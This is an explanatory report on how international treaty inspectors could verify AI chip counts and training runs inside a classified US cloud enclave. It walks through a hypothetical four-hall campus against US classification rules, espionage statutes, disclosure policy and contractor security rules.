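# Treaty inspection of classified cloud facilities under US security and export law

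## Classified clouds and what a treaty inspector would ask to see

In a treaty inspection of a classified cloud facility, inspectors from another state or an international body would enter a building where a US company handles military or intelligence secrets, to check whether the United States is keeping an agreement on AI. Nobody has done this, and no treaty yet calls for it. But frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones) have begun to run on the networks inside these buildings. A chip that can run such a model can usually help to train one, so a state could use uncounted chips to evade a treaty that limited AI development.

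A foreign inspector holds no US security clearance. Before the visit, someone would have to make sure it complied with US rules on secrecy, the approval of secure rooms and technology exports. Different officials administer each set of rules, and none of the rules were written with an AI treaty in mind.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

The president sets the US classification system by executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines three levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure. The levels are Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

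The US government classifies information, and a machine is classified only because of the information it contains or reveals. Nvidia publishes the specifications of its AI chips, but the fact that a particular agency has 3,000 of them in a particular building may be Secret. So may a customer's name on a work order or a diagram of the cabling. An inspector who came only to count chips could therefore learn classified information without reading anything on a screen.

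An American who wants to see classified information needs a clearance, which is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust the person with information up to a given level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", which means that someone who already lawfully holds the information has judged that this person requires it for a specific government task. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore gives access to very little. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, so a foreign inspector could see classified information only through the separate authority that some officials have to release it to foreigners.

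Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that requires special access approval in addition to an ordinary clearance. It mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. SCI is divided into compartments, and approval for one does not give an analyst access to another. It is not a classification level above Top Secret, though people often describe it that way. Staff may keep and discuss SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building approved for that use by an intelligence-agency officer called the accrediting official.

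### How a classified region differs from a commercial one

A cloud region is a group of data centers from which a company rents out computing. In a commercial region, thousands of customers share the same halls and often the same servers. The machines connect to the internet, and the engineers who maintain them may work in another country.

A classified enclave is a part of a cloud company's infrastructure, physically and electronically separate from the rest, that the government has approved to hold classified information. It may be a whole building or one hall on a larger campus. Guards, locks and alarms control who enters. Its network has no ordinary connection to the internet and reaches government users over encrypted lines. Its staff hold clearances, and an engineer elsewhere in the company cannot simply log in to fix a fault. New software comes in through a controlled transfer point.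 Failed drives generally do not go back to the manufacturer, because they may still hold secrets. To do this work, a company must be a cleared provider, meaning the government has granted it a facility clearance, the corporate counterpart of a personal clearance.

The separation between classified and commercial halls has limits. A classified hall on a shared campus may use the same substation and cooling plant as its commercial neighbors, and its servers may be the same models. An inspector standing in the aisle might struggle to tell the two apart.

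The Defense Department sorts cloud systems by Impact Level. Impact Level 5 is the highest tier for sensitive but unclassified information. Impact Level 6 covers information up to Secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* explains. Impact Level 7 is for more highly classified systems, though Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls the term only "semi-official".

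### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements to put commercial frontier AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The first announcement named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Oracle joined a few hours later. The department said the companies would deploy their systems "for lawful operational use" to support warfighting, intelligence and what it calls enterprise operations.

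Breaking Defense reported that all eight companies' AI now had approval for both levels, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish whether every company had full authorization or some were still on an expedited path toward it. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions, though a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were finalizing details. The department did not say when the models would become available or how much it would pay, and Federal News Network found it unclear how the department planned to use the models. At least one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, was already in use on classified networks before the announcement, so the general situation does not depend on how quickly these eight companies move.

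The larger gaps for an arms-control reader are the number of chips and whose buildings will house them, which none of the three reports gives. The department describes deployment, which means running finished models, but does not say whether anyone will also train or adapt models on classified data. The list includes companies that own data centers, companies that make models, and one that makes chips. A single rack could therefore involve a data center owner, a model developer and a government customer, and each might influence what an inspector sees.

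### What there would be to check

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest study of how states could check an AI agreement. Its proposals center on chips because developers make AI from data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is a physical thing that stays where someone put it.

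They also make some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, two of which matter a lot here. The first is that a developer can spread one large training run across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. The second is that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes that a treaty may still have to cover. If both hold, negotiators cannot exempt a classified hall on the grounds that it is small or special, since even a small hall could be handling part of a forbidden run.

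The number and location of chips would be the simplest things to check. The host state would declare how many chips are at each site. To verify that figure, inspectors would need to see every rack and open a sample of servers to confirm that they contain the declared number of chips. They would check serial numbers against the declaration. They would also want to look inside rooms labeled as storage on the floor plan and compare the hall's electrical load with what the declared chips should draw.

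Counting is subject to what Harack and colleagues describe as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can easily show that a thing exists, but has great trouble showing that no other such thing exists anywhere. Inspectors get around this partly by starting from declarations and then looking for omissions. They can also track the country's known chips. Because chips are finite, the more of them inspectors account for, the less computing is left for anything hidden, although secret chip production would make that estimate wrong.

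It is much harder to tell whether a large training run is under way, because a server training a model looks the same as one answering users' questions. An inspector would have to measure something over time, such as power draw or the traffic between servers, which is informative because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging intermediate results. The inspector could instead ask for logs showing which jobs ran, for whom and for how long. Even generous data on hardware use does not let an outsider classify workloads reliably, as Harack and colleagues note, and an operator could break one big run into a thousand small jobs. They think random checks on small jobs would be enough to catch evasion on a serious scale, but each check means examining what some customer was computing.

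Their proposed way out is to have machines do the examining:

1. Hardware in the data center, either in the AI chips or in the network equipment, produces a cryptographic commitment to the data passing through. This is a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
2. The host later supplies the real data to a neutral data center, which both sides have built and both have checked.
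3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment and test them against the treaty's rules.
4. Only the verdict comes out.

The second step is the awkward one for a classified hall. The data may include Secret prompts and documents, and sending them to a building that a rival helped construct would be a decision about disclosure, no matter how good the cryptography is.

The remaining check is whether declared equipment is intact. An inspector who counted the chips in March wants to confirm in September that they are the same chips, that nobody has rewired them into a larger cluster, and that any monitoring device still works as installed. The inspector would examine seals and tags, compare the cabling with earlier photographs, and test the monitoring device or replace it. Nobody can verify the whole internal structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues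 put more hope in separate devices outside the chip, which both sides could design together and examine closely. They think engineers might build and install these in as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside the chips. Such a device would be harder to use in a classified hall, because it would bring partly foreign electronics into a room meant to keep them out.

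### Transparency against security

All of this is subject to what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. A state must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but what it reveals may make it less safe. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons may also learn about the base's defenses.

The severity of the tradeoff depends, on their account, on three things. The first is how sensitive the exposed information is. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his personal security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. The second is how much the inspection method reveals beyond compliance. A method that revealed nothing else would involve no tradeoff, but a serious check on biological weapons would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian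 biotechnology firms, which is one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. The third is how much the other side already knows from satellites and spies, since a host loses nothing by showing a rival what it has already seen.

Harack and colleagues expect militaries to resist disclosing where all their chips are, because an attacker could use the list, even for a cyberattack well short of war. That worry is probably weaker for a classified cloud hall on a commercial campus than for a secret base, because the building's location is public and a rival's analysts can estimate its power supply from satellite images. But the rival may not know which agency is inside or how much computing it has, and a chip count would largely reveal the amount of computing. Checking for a training run is a bigger problem, because the most direct evidence is the secret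 work itself.

States would need human inspectors even if they waited for better hardware. Harack and colleagues lean toward waiting, because they regard checks that rely on people as quick to set up but too leaky and unreliable to support an agreement on their own. They estimate that states could not verify rules on data-center computing if they adopted them today, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Yet their hardware schemes presume that both sides have first inspected all the equipment and then kept it under continuous monitoring, so someone would still have to enter the facility at least once.

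They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors could visit later without a security crisis. The May 2026 agreements do the opposite by bringing frontier AI onto the Defense Department's most closely guarded networks.

Disputes over access have narrowed a treaty before. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The treaty they signed that August included no on-site inspections and did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

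### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about inspections. Shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that involve national security. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the Chinese account of the summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, confirmed the dialogue and the channel and said the next round of talks would be in November.

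Lonergan concludes that these steps are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to try to avoid accidents. Even for confidence-building measures, the details are thin. In mid-November, before the next round of talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

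Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise also does not limit AI development, and counting chips could not confirm that it was being kept.

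That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent remotely. Officials who object to a Chinese company using these chips over a network would be hard to persuade to allow a Chinese inspector near them in person.

No treaty yet allows anyone to ask to see a classified hall, though researchers are somewhat ahead of the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by a group of Chinese and Western scholars, discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into claims that each could check. The scholars say that workable arrangements still need research, testing and the involvement of public authorities. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

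### One site, one classified hall

Suppose a treaty required each party to declare its AI chips site by site, give notice of any training run above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and leave inspectors' seals and monitoring devices undisturbed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 used the same threshold to identify models that might pose systemic risk.

A cleared US cloud provider owns a campus with four data halls. Halls A, B and C serve commercial customers and together hold 36,000 AI chips. Hall D is a classified enclave with 4,000 more. Most of Hall D runs Impact Level 6 systems for a Defense Department office, which is the contracting agency, meaning the customer whose contract brings in the classified information. An intelligence agency uses 800 of Hall D's 4,000 chips, which are in a smaller locked room, a SCIF, at the back. All four halls share one substation.

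Hall D holds a tenth of the campus's chips, and simple arithmetic shows why inspectors would not ignore it. The computing that goes into a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed which the run really achieves, times the duration. Take a speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and assume that the run achieves 40 percent of it. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, Hall D could perform:

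4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just over the treaty's threshold, and newer chips would reach it sooner. Even if inspectors cleared every chip in Halls A, B and C, they could not rule out a forbidden run on this campus.

Four inspectors from an international body, one of them a Chinese national, have finished inspecting the commercial halls. They now ask to count the chips in Hall D, determine whether a large training run is under way there, and check the seals on its network equipment. The company's security manager has to work out what they may lawfully see, who must approve it, and what the company could offer instead if they are not allowed in.

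## Who may release classified information to a foreign inspector

The security manager must first find out whether what the inspectors want to see in Hall D is classified. If it isn't, secrecy law doesn't prevent the company from showing it to them, though export rules and the contract may. If it is, the company cannot decide to show it to a foreigner, even in its own building. A government official must approve, and which official depends on whose information it is.

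### When a chip count becomes a secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governed classification as of August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). A president could replace the order at any time. ISOO, which is part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system.

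An official may classify information only if all of these are true:

1. The official holds "original classification authority", a power that comes from the president directly or by written delegation.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or produced or commissioned it.
3. The information concerns one of eight subjects, among them military operations, intelligence activities, cryptology, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of installations and infrastructure.
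4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from unauthorized disclosure.

The chip counts for Halls A, B and C fail the second test because they are the company's own business facts. Hall D's count probably passes all four tests, because the company installed those chips for government customers and the number shows roughly how much computing those customers can do.

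The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, so they could not properly classify a chip count to hide a treaty breach. However, they could usually justify classifying a count of military chips on ordinary security grounds.

In practice, company staff rely on the agency's classification guide instead of working through the four tests themselves. The guide lists facts about a program and the level the agency has assigned to each. Agencies had more than two thousand guides in use when Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The guides for classified cloud contracts are not public, so outsiders can only infer their contents from the order's categories. A plausible guide might treat the campus's address as unclassified, the link between Hall D and the Defense Department office as Confidential,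 and the number of chips serving that office as Secret.

Harmless facts can also become classified in combination. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that merits classification and that the separate items do not reveal. Power data show how this could happen on the example campus. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and that the substation supplies 56 megawatts. The inspectors have already counted 36,000 chips in the commercial halls:

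36,000 × 1.4 kW = 50.4 MW

56 MW − 50.4 MW = 5.6 MW

5.6 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = 4,000 chips

The substation reading and the commercial counts are each harmless alone, but anyone who has both and knows which customers use Hall D can work out how much computing those customers have. The company could therefore help to reveal a Secret figure without letting anyone into Hall D. The figure would not stop being classified just because a rival had worked it out, since under the order an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information.

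Inspectors will also raise questions that no guide covers, such as whether an hourly record of the hall's power draw is classified. A contractor who thinks that new information may need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. That is too slow if inspectors give only a few days' notice. A cleared employee who thinks the agency has classified too much can challenge the decision, but the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. ISOO reported that more than half were there because agencies had missed their own deadlines.

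### Whose consent it takes

An individual inspector cannot meet the order's ordinary conditions for access, which begin with an official finding of eligibility. But the order has separate rules for disclosure to foreign governments, which it defines to include international organizations of governments. An inspection of Hall D would therefore be a disclosure to the body that sent the inspectors. An agency holding another agency's information may disclose it to such a body if the originating agency consents, or in accordance with a statute, the order and its directives, or the president's direction.

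One hall may hold information from several originators. The Defense Department office can consent to the release of its own information, but not of the intelligence agency's information in the SCIF. If the servers hold an ally's intelligence reports, the ally also has a say in their release. The order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information would cause damage.

The president can override reluctant agencies. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which the Congressional Research Service (2022) cites on this point, the Supreme Court traced the power to control national security information mainly to the president's constitutional role. A president could direct agencies to show Hall D to the inspectors, or could declassify what they would see. Presidents can also delegate the power to declassify very broadly. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that in July 2026 President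 Trump said Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, and that a former official warned this could expose cyber exploits and get people killed. Declassification is poorly suited to inspections because it removes protection from the information altogether, whereas foreign disclosure lets four inspectors see a rack while its details stay classified for everyone else.

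Current presidential policy leans against releasing classified information to foreign inspectors. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that President Trump told agencies in a June 2026 memo to keep foreign adversaries away from frontier models and the data centers that run them.

### The criminal statutes

Anyone who shows the inspectors classified material without authority may be committing a crime. The main statutes differ in the information they cover and the state of mind they require.

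| Statute | Information | What a prosecutor must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 USC 793 | National defense information, whether or not anyone has classified it | Several offenses. They include willfully giving it to someone not entitled to it, and losing it through gross negligence | 10 years |
| 18 USC 794 | National defense information | Giving it to a foreign government or its agents or citizens, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
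| 18 USC 798 | Classified information about codes, cryptographic equipment and communications intelligence | Knowingly and willfully giving it to an unauthorized person. Intent to harm is unnecessary | 10 years |
| 50 USC 783 | Any information classified as affecting US security | A federal officer or employee gave it to someone they knew, or had reason to believe, was a foreign government's agent | 10 years |
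| 42 USC 2274 | Nuclear weapons data and related secrets | Communicating it with intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that it will do so | Life with intent, otherwise 10 years |

Good intentions would be a weak defense, because Section 794 applies if the disclosure benefits a foreign nation, even if it does not harm the United States. An honest inspection does benefit the other country, which learns whether the United States is complying. The section also covers disclosures to foreign citizens, so a disclosure to the Chinese inspector might still be covered even though an international body employs the inspector.

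Whether releasing classified information to a foreign inspector is a crime depends on authorization. Under Section 793, passing on information is an offense only if the recipient is not "entitled" to it. Section 783 does not apply to disclosures that are specifically authorized (Combs, 2026, *Communication of Classified Information by Government Employee*). The text of Section 794 has no such exception. Prosecutors do not treat officially approved disclosures as espionage, but Congress could remove the doubt in an implementing act, the domestic statute that gives a treaty's inspection duties legal force.

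Section 783's ban on communicating secrets applies to federal employees, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2057*, so it would cover a Defense Department escort but not the cloud company's own guard. The guard could still be prosecuted under section 793. A separate part of section 783 makes it an offense for a foreign agent to receive the information, so the inspectors also have reason to want the authorization in writing.

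Section 798 matters because the inspectors want to check seals on network equipment. Hall D's traffic leaves through encryption devices, and the statute covers classified information about the design, use or maintenance of such devices. Only the president, or the head of an agency the president has designated for communications intelligence, can authorize someone to receive that information. The Defense Department office that pays for the hall could not authorize it. Photographs are also a risk because other sections of the Espionage Act cover pictures and sketches of defense installations.

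### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets up a separate regime for Restricted Data. This category covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except for anything the government has formally removed. The statute makes this information classified as soon as it exists, without anyone having to decide to classify it. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name and mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, including information such as stockpile sizes.

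The US government may disclose either kind to a foreign government only under an "agreement for cooperation", a formal agreement whose terms the Act prescribes. The general disclosure policies for military information and intelligence do not apply, so an exception to them would not permit disclosure. If a treaty required the government to show such data, Congress might have to amend the Act.

A job log from Hall D might be Restricted Data if the Defense Department office used the hall to simulate warheads, but a count of the hall's racks almost certainly would not be. Government customers could avoid most of this problem by keeping nuclear weapons work on separate machines whose logs inspectors would never need.

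### Military information and the National Disclosure Policy

For most of Hall D, the decision would fall under the National Disclosure Policy, which covers the whole government and governs showing classified military information to foreign governments and international organizations. Only officials who need the policy can read it, but its main terms are set out in a Department of Defense directive that the department still uses, *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992).

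Disclosure must be consistent with US foreign policy toward the recipient and with US military and security objectives. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of what it discloses. Officials may disclose only what the purpose requires. An inspection treaty could meet the last two criteria, because American inspectors would see Chinese data halls in return and a chip count is a narrow disclosure. Protection by the recipient would be the hardest criterion to meet.

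A proposed disclosure that does not satisfy the policy needs an exception from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, or from the National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members come from the State Department, the intelligence community, the military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An older handbook on the FAS website requires the requesting office to support its case with decisions by the president, the National Security Council or other senior policymakers, and a ratified treaty would be strong support.

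The United States has made exceptions for a rival before. Between 2007 and 2011, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency asked three times for permission to disclose classified information about missile-defense flight tests to Russia. The committee allowed only oral and visual disclosure, under controlled conditions (Aftergood, 2017, *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments*). Russian observers attended two of the tests, and the agency never invited them to the third. As of 2016, the agency had sought no exception for China. The Russian case is encouraging for visual inspection, but the Pentagon chose the events and controlled what the visitors saw, whereas treaty inspectors would want to choose which racks to open.

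How quickly a request is reviewed depends heavily on its political priority. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process in *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). The committee has 10 days to review an exception, but other reviews may have no deadline, and any one of the reviewing bodies can block a request. Officials told GAO that nobody is in charge of the whole process, which they called "hydra-headed". The National Security Agency, which leads the communications security review, aims to finish within 10 days but has no deadline. Yet officials completed some reviews for Ukraine within hours in 2022 by working overtime and putting other cases aside.

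The department would do better to decide before any inspector arrives. It already writes "anticipatory policies," which set the terms for sharing a technology with a group of countries before any of them asks. For Hall D, it could pair such a policy with a delegation letter, which specifies what a local official may disclose and how. The letter might allow inspectors to look at the outside of every rack and the inside of a random sample, but prohibit them from copying logs or photographing cabling.

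The Department of Defense directive also requires officials to approve in advance any proposal to a foreign government that could lead to the disclosure of classified military information, so that nobody creates a false impression of what the United States will share. American negotiators would break this policy if they offered access to classified halls before asking the owners.

### Intelligence and ICD 403

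The 800 chips in the SCIF probably come under different rules. Intelligence Community Directive 403 (ICD 403), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, covers what US intelligence agencies may share with foreign entities. It was written mainly for reports and analysis, and the number of chips in an agency's computer room may not count as "national intelligence". But the agency would probably treat that number as a clue to its sources and methods and insist on equivalent controls.

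The directive separates disclosure, in which a foreigner sees or hears the intelligence, from release, in which the foreigner keeps a copy. Letting an inspector look at a rack is disclosure, while letting the inspector take home a photograph or a log file is release.

Agency heads and the officers they appoint decide routine cases, generally within seven working days. A case involving China or a new inspectorate would not be routine. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release*, adding a recipient nation or a topic to existing arrangements is a "significant expansion". The director of national intelligence or a designee must approve it, after consultation with the CIA and a foreign policy review by the State Department. The director also settles disputes between agencies and can authorize disclosures to carry out National Security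 Council policy.

Some of these rules would help an inspection treaty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* counts support for a treaty as a benefit that can justify disclosure. Agencies normally need to expect that the recipient will protect the intelligence adequately, but ICD 403 allows exceptions where the benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak. An official could therefore approve a narrow disclosure to inspectors from a rival state without expecting that state to protect the intelligence.

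### What an inspectorate or China would need

Countries that regularly receive US secrets usually have a general security agreement with the United States. The agreement requires each side to protect the other's information, use it only for agreed purposes and keep it from third countries. It does not commit either side to share information or authorize any release, according to *International security requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Philippines signed such an agreement in November 2024 (Chi 2024, *Philippines, US sign key military intel pact*), but a Philippine inspector at Hall D would still need a separate disclosure decision.

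China has no publicly known agreement of this kind, and a general one seems implausible. The Pentagon's directive allows the parties to put the same protections into an agreement for a single program instead. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement* provides for visits arranged through government channels, reports of any compromise, and visits by each side's security officials to check the other's precautions. Negotiators could adapt those terms for a treaty annex.

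The recipient government must usually confirm that each person who will see military secrets holds a suitable clearance. This condition would still be hard to apply to the Chinese inspector, because the assurance would have to come from Beijing or from the inspectorate, and US officials would have to decide whether to believe it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, would make the assurance harder to trust.

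The other condition bars the recipient from passing information to third countries without written US permission. This is a problem for an international inspectorate, which exists to report to its members. The inspectorate might qualify as a recipient, because US policy recognizes organizations that governments create by agreement, but it would need its own system for clearing staff and storing secrets. It could then limit its reports to whether the declaration was correct, and keep the supporting details in its files or leave them at the site.

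### The inspectors' list

Agencies do not publish their guides, so the middle column below is inferred from the executive order's categories. It assumes the company has not yet covered or removed anything.

| What the inspectors want | Likely status | Who could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Campus address and total power supply | Unclassified | The company, within the limits of its contracts |
| Names of Hall D's customers | Unclassified to Secret, perhaps higher for the intelligence agency | Each agency, for itself |
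| Chip count in the main part of Hall D | Up to Secret | The Defense Department's disclosure officials, with an exception almost certainly needed for China |
| Chip count in the SCIF | Secret or above, possibly SCI | The intelligence agency, with the national intelligence director's approval for a new recipient |
| Chip models and serial numbers | Individually unclassified, but a full list could be classified by compilation | The contracting agency for those chips |
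| Hall D's power draw over time | Possibly classified by compilation, since it shows when customers are busy | Both agencies together |
| Job logs and network traffic | As high as the most secret work they reveal | Every agency whose work appears, and any ally whose information does |
| Cabling, or photographs of it | Probably classified, because it can reveal vulnerabilities | The contracting agency for that equipment |
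| Seals on ordinary network switches | Probably unclassified, though nearby labels and screens may not be | The contracting agency, if any release is needed |
| Encryption devices | Possibly classified and subject to section 798 | The president or the head of a designated communications-intelligence agency |
| Nuclear weapons data in any record | Restricted Data | Nobody, unless an agreement for cooperation permits it |

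The chip count could be the easiest classified item to release, because the treaty's declaration might already contain it. If the United States declared Hall D separately, officials would have to approve releasing its count of 4,000 chips before sending the declaration. Inspectors who then counted 4,000 would learn little new. If the declaration gave only the campus total of 40,000, the count inside Hall D would be a new disclosure.

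## What a cleared provider must do when a foreign inspector asks to visit

Even if the Defense Department is willing to let the inspectors count the chips in Hall D, the security manager cannot unlock the door just because an official phones to say so. The company has its own duties under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the security rules that bind cleared contractors. The current text, as of July 2026, is 32 CFR Part 117.

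The Defense Department and its cleared contractors host thousands of official foreign visitors a year, according to *Foreign National Visits and Assignments Program*, from the Defense Technology Security Administration, which writes the department's policy on such visits. But Part 117's examples of long-stay visitors come from joint ventures, multinational programs and commercial sales, where the company and the visitor want to work together, while a treaty inspector would be there to check up on the host.

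### How a company gets and keeps its clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it on the basis that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of work. Under section 117.9, the company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct and employ enough cleared people to run its security program. Its senior manager, the head of its insider-threat program and its facility security officer (the security manager in the Hall D example) must also hold clearances.

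For defense work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees cleared companies. The director of national intelligence keeps authority over sensitive compartmented information (SCI), so the security manager has to deal with officials outside DCSA about the SCI facility at the back of Hall D.

A clearance lasts until the government ends it. DCSA reviews each company's security from time to time, sometimes without notice, and its reviewers may examine every area and container the company controls. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the result in writing. If foreign inspectors entered Hall D, DCSA's next review would almost certainly cover their visit.

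A provider cannot solve this problem by getting the inspectors cleared. An international inspectorate could not get a facility clearance because it is not organized under US law. DCSA can occasionally give a noncitizen limited access to Secret information, but only if the person works for the contractor and has rare skills urgently needed for a US government contract. This access never covers intelligence or communications security information, or information that officials have not found releasable to the person's own country.

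### What the contract lets the company disclose

Under section 117.19(b)(3), a company may give non-public US government information to foreign persons only as its contract specifies. If the contract doesn't mention the subject, the company may not disclose any of this information. The rule also covers unclassified information that isn't public, such as an unclassified maintenance schedule that the Defense Department office emailed to the company.

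For classified information, section 117.15(h)(5) also requires that the contract specify the disclosure and that the agency controlling the information authorize it in writing. An official's spoken assurance at the gate would meet neither requirement. The director of national intelligence must authorize disclosures of SCI, and the National Security Agency must authorize disclosures of communications security information.

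The main contract document is the security classification specification, usually form DD 254, in which the contracting agency identifies the information that needs protection. The agency must also supply disclosure guidance, and the company may not reuse guidance from an earlier contract unless the government tells it to in writing. Hall D involves at least two contracts, one with the Defense Department office and one with the intelligence agency. The company could not help inspectors count the whole hall until both contracts allowed it.

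The company also needs permission to share one agency's classified information with another federal agency. If the State Department sent an official to accompany the inspectors, the security manager might be unable to tell that official what was in the SCIF unless someone had arranged permission before the visit.

Unless the contracting agency objects, the company may reveal a few facts about a classified contract without asking permission, including its existence, its general subject and usually its total value. The company must withhold the value if it would reveal a classified quantity of equipment. For example, if installing a chip costs $50,000, anyone can work out that a $200 million contract probably pays for about 4,000 chips. Without the value, the other facts would not help inspectors much.

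### The route a visit request must take

The four inspectors, standing outside Hall D, have asked to enter. The company cannot process that request because, under section 117.19(e)(3), the visitor's own government must send a request for a classified visit to the US government, normally through its embassy.

This rule is hard for an international inspectorate to follow because it has no embassy and its four inspectors may come from four countries. Part 117 lets a NATO security certificate accompany a NATO visit request, but it has no equivalent for inspectorates. As the rule stands, a Chinese inspector's request would probably have to come from the Chinese embassy.

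The company may be unable to avoid these rules by making the visit unclassified. A visit is classified if the visitor is expected to need access to classified information, and "access" means the ability and opportunity to learn it. An inspector who can read a label has access to what is on it, even without writing it down. Staff could cover labels and switch off screens, but that would not be enough if the number of racks were itself Secret. The Department of Defense directive on foreign visits might also apply to an unclassified visit. It covers all foreign nationals who visit cleared contractors, except on visits that the department does not sponsor and that involve only unclassified information that export rules allow the company to release.

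Before hosting a classified visit, the company must determine that the visit is necessary and that its purpose cannot be achieved without classified information. So the security manager should first ask whether power records or other evidence would satisfy the inspectors. The US agency can then answer in three ways, and section 117.19(e)(3) sets no deadline for its answer.

If the agency approves the visit, it tells the company which classified and unclassified information it may disclose, and with what limits. The company may still refuse the visit, for example because opening servers would interrupt a customer's work or because its lawyers find the instructions too vague. Under a treaty, such a refusal could put the United States in breach even though the government had approved the visit.

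If the agency denies the request, it gives its reasons to the company and the requesting government. The company may still receive the visitors, but may show them only information in the public domain. That is much narrower than "unclassified", and would cover almost nothing in Hall D. If one request covered all four halls, a denial might arguably also stop the company from showing its unpublished chip counts for Halls A, B and C during the same visit. It would be safer to make a separate request for Hall D.

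**No decision.** The agency declines to rule if the visit does not support a US government program. The visit may then go ahead if the company has any export authorization it needs and the visitor's government has vouched for the visitor. The disclosure rules still apply even without the agency's approval. An export license can serve as a disclosure authorization, but the contract must also provide for the disclosure. The decision would therefore fall to a company that had no power to make it. To prevent this, the government would need to treat treaty inspections as a US program from the start.

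A visit of a few days needs no more than this. But treaty inspectors might be on the campus for months, and Part 117 allows long visits only when they are essential under a contract or government agreement. A treaty would presumably qualify. The company would have to notify DCSA in advance and normally write a technology control plan for keeping foreign nationals away from information they are not authorized to have. For Hall D, the plan might require distinctive badges, a constant escort and a separate workroom with no connection to the hall's network.

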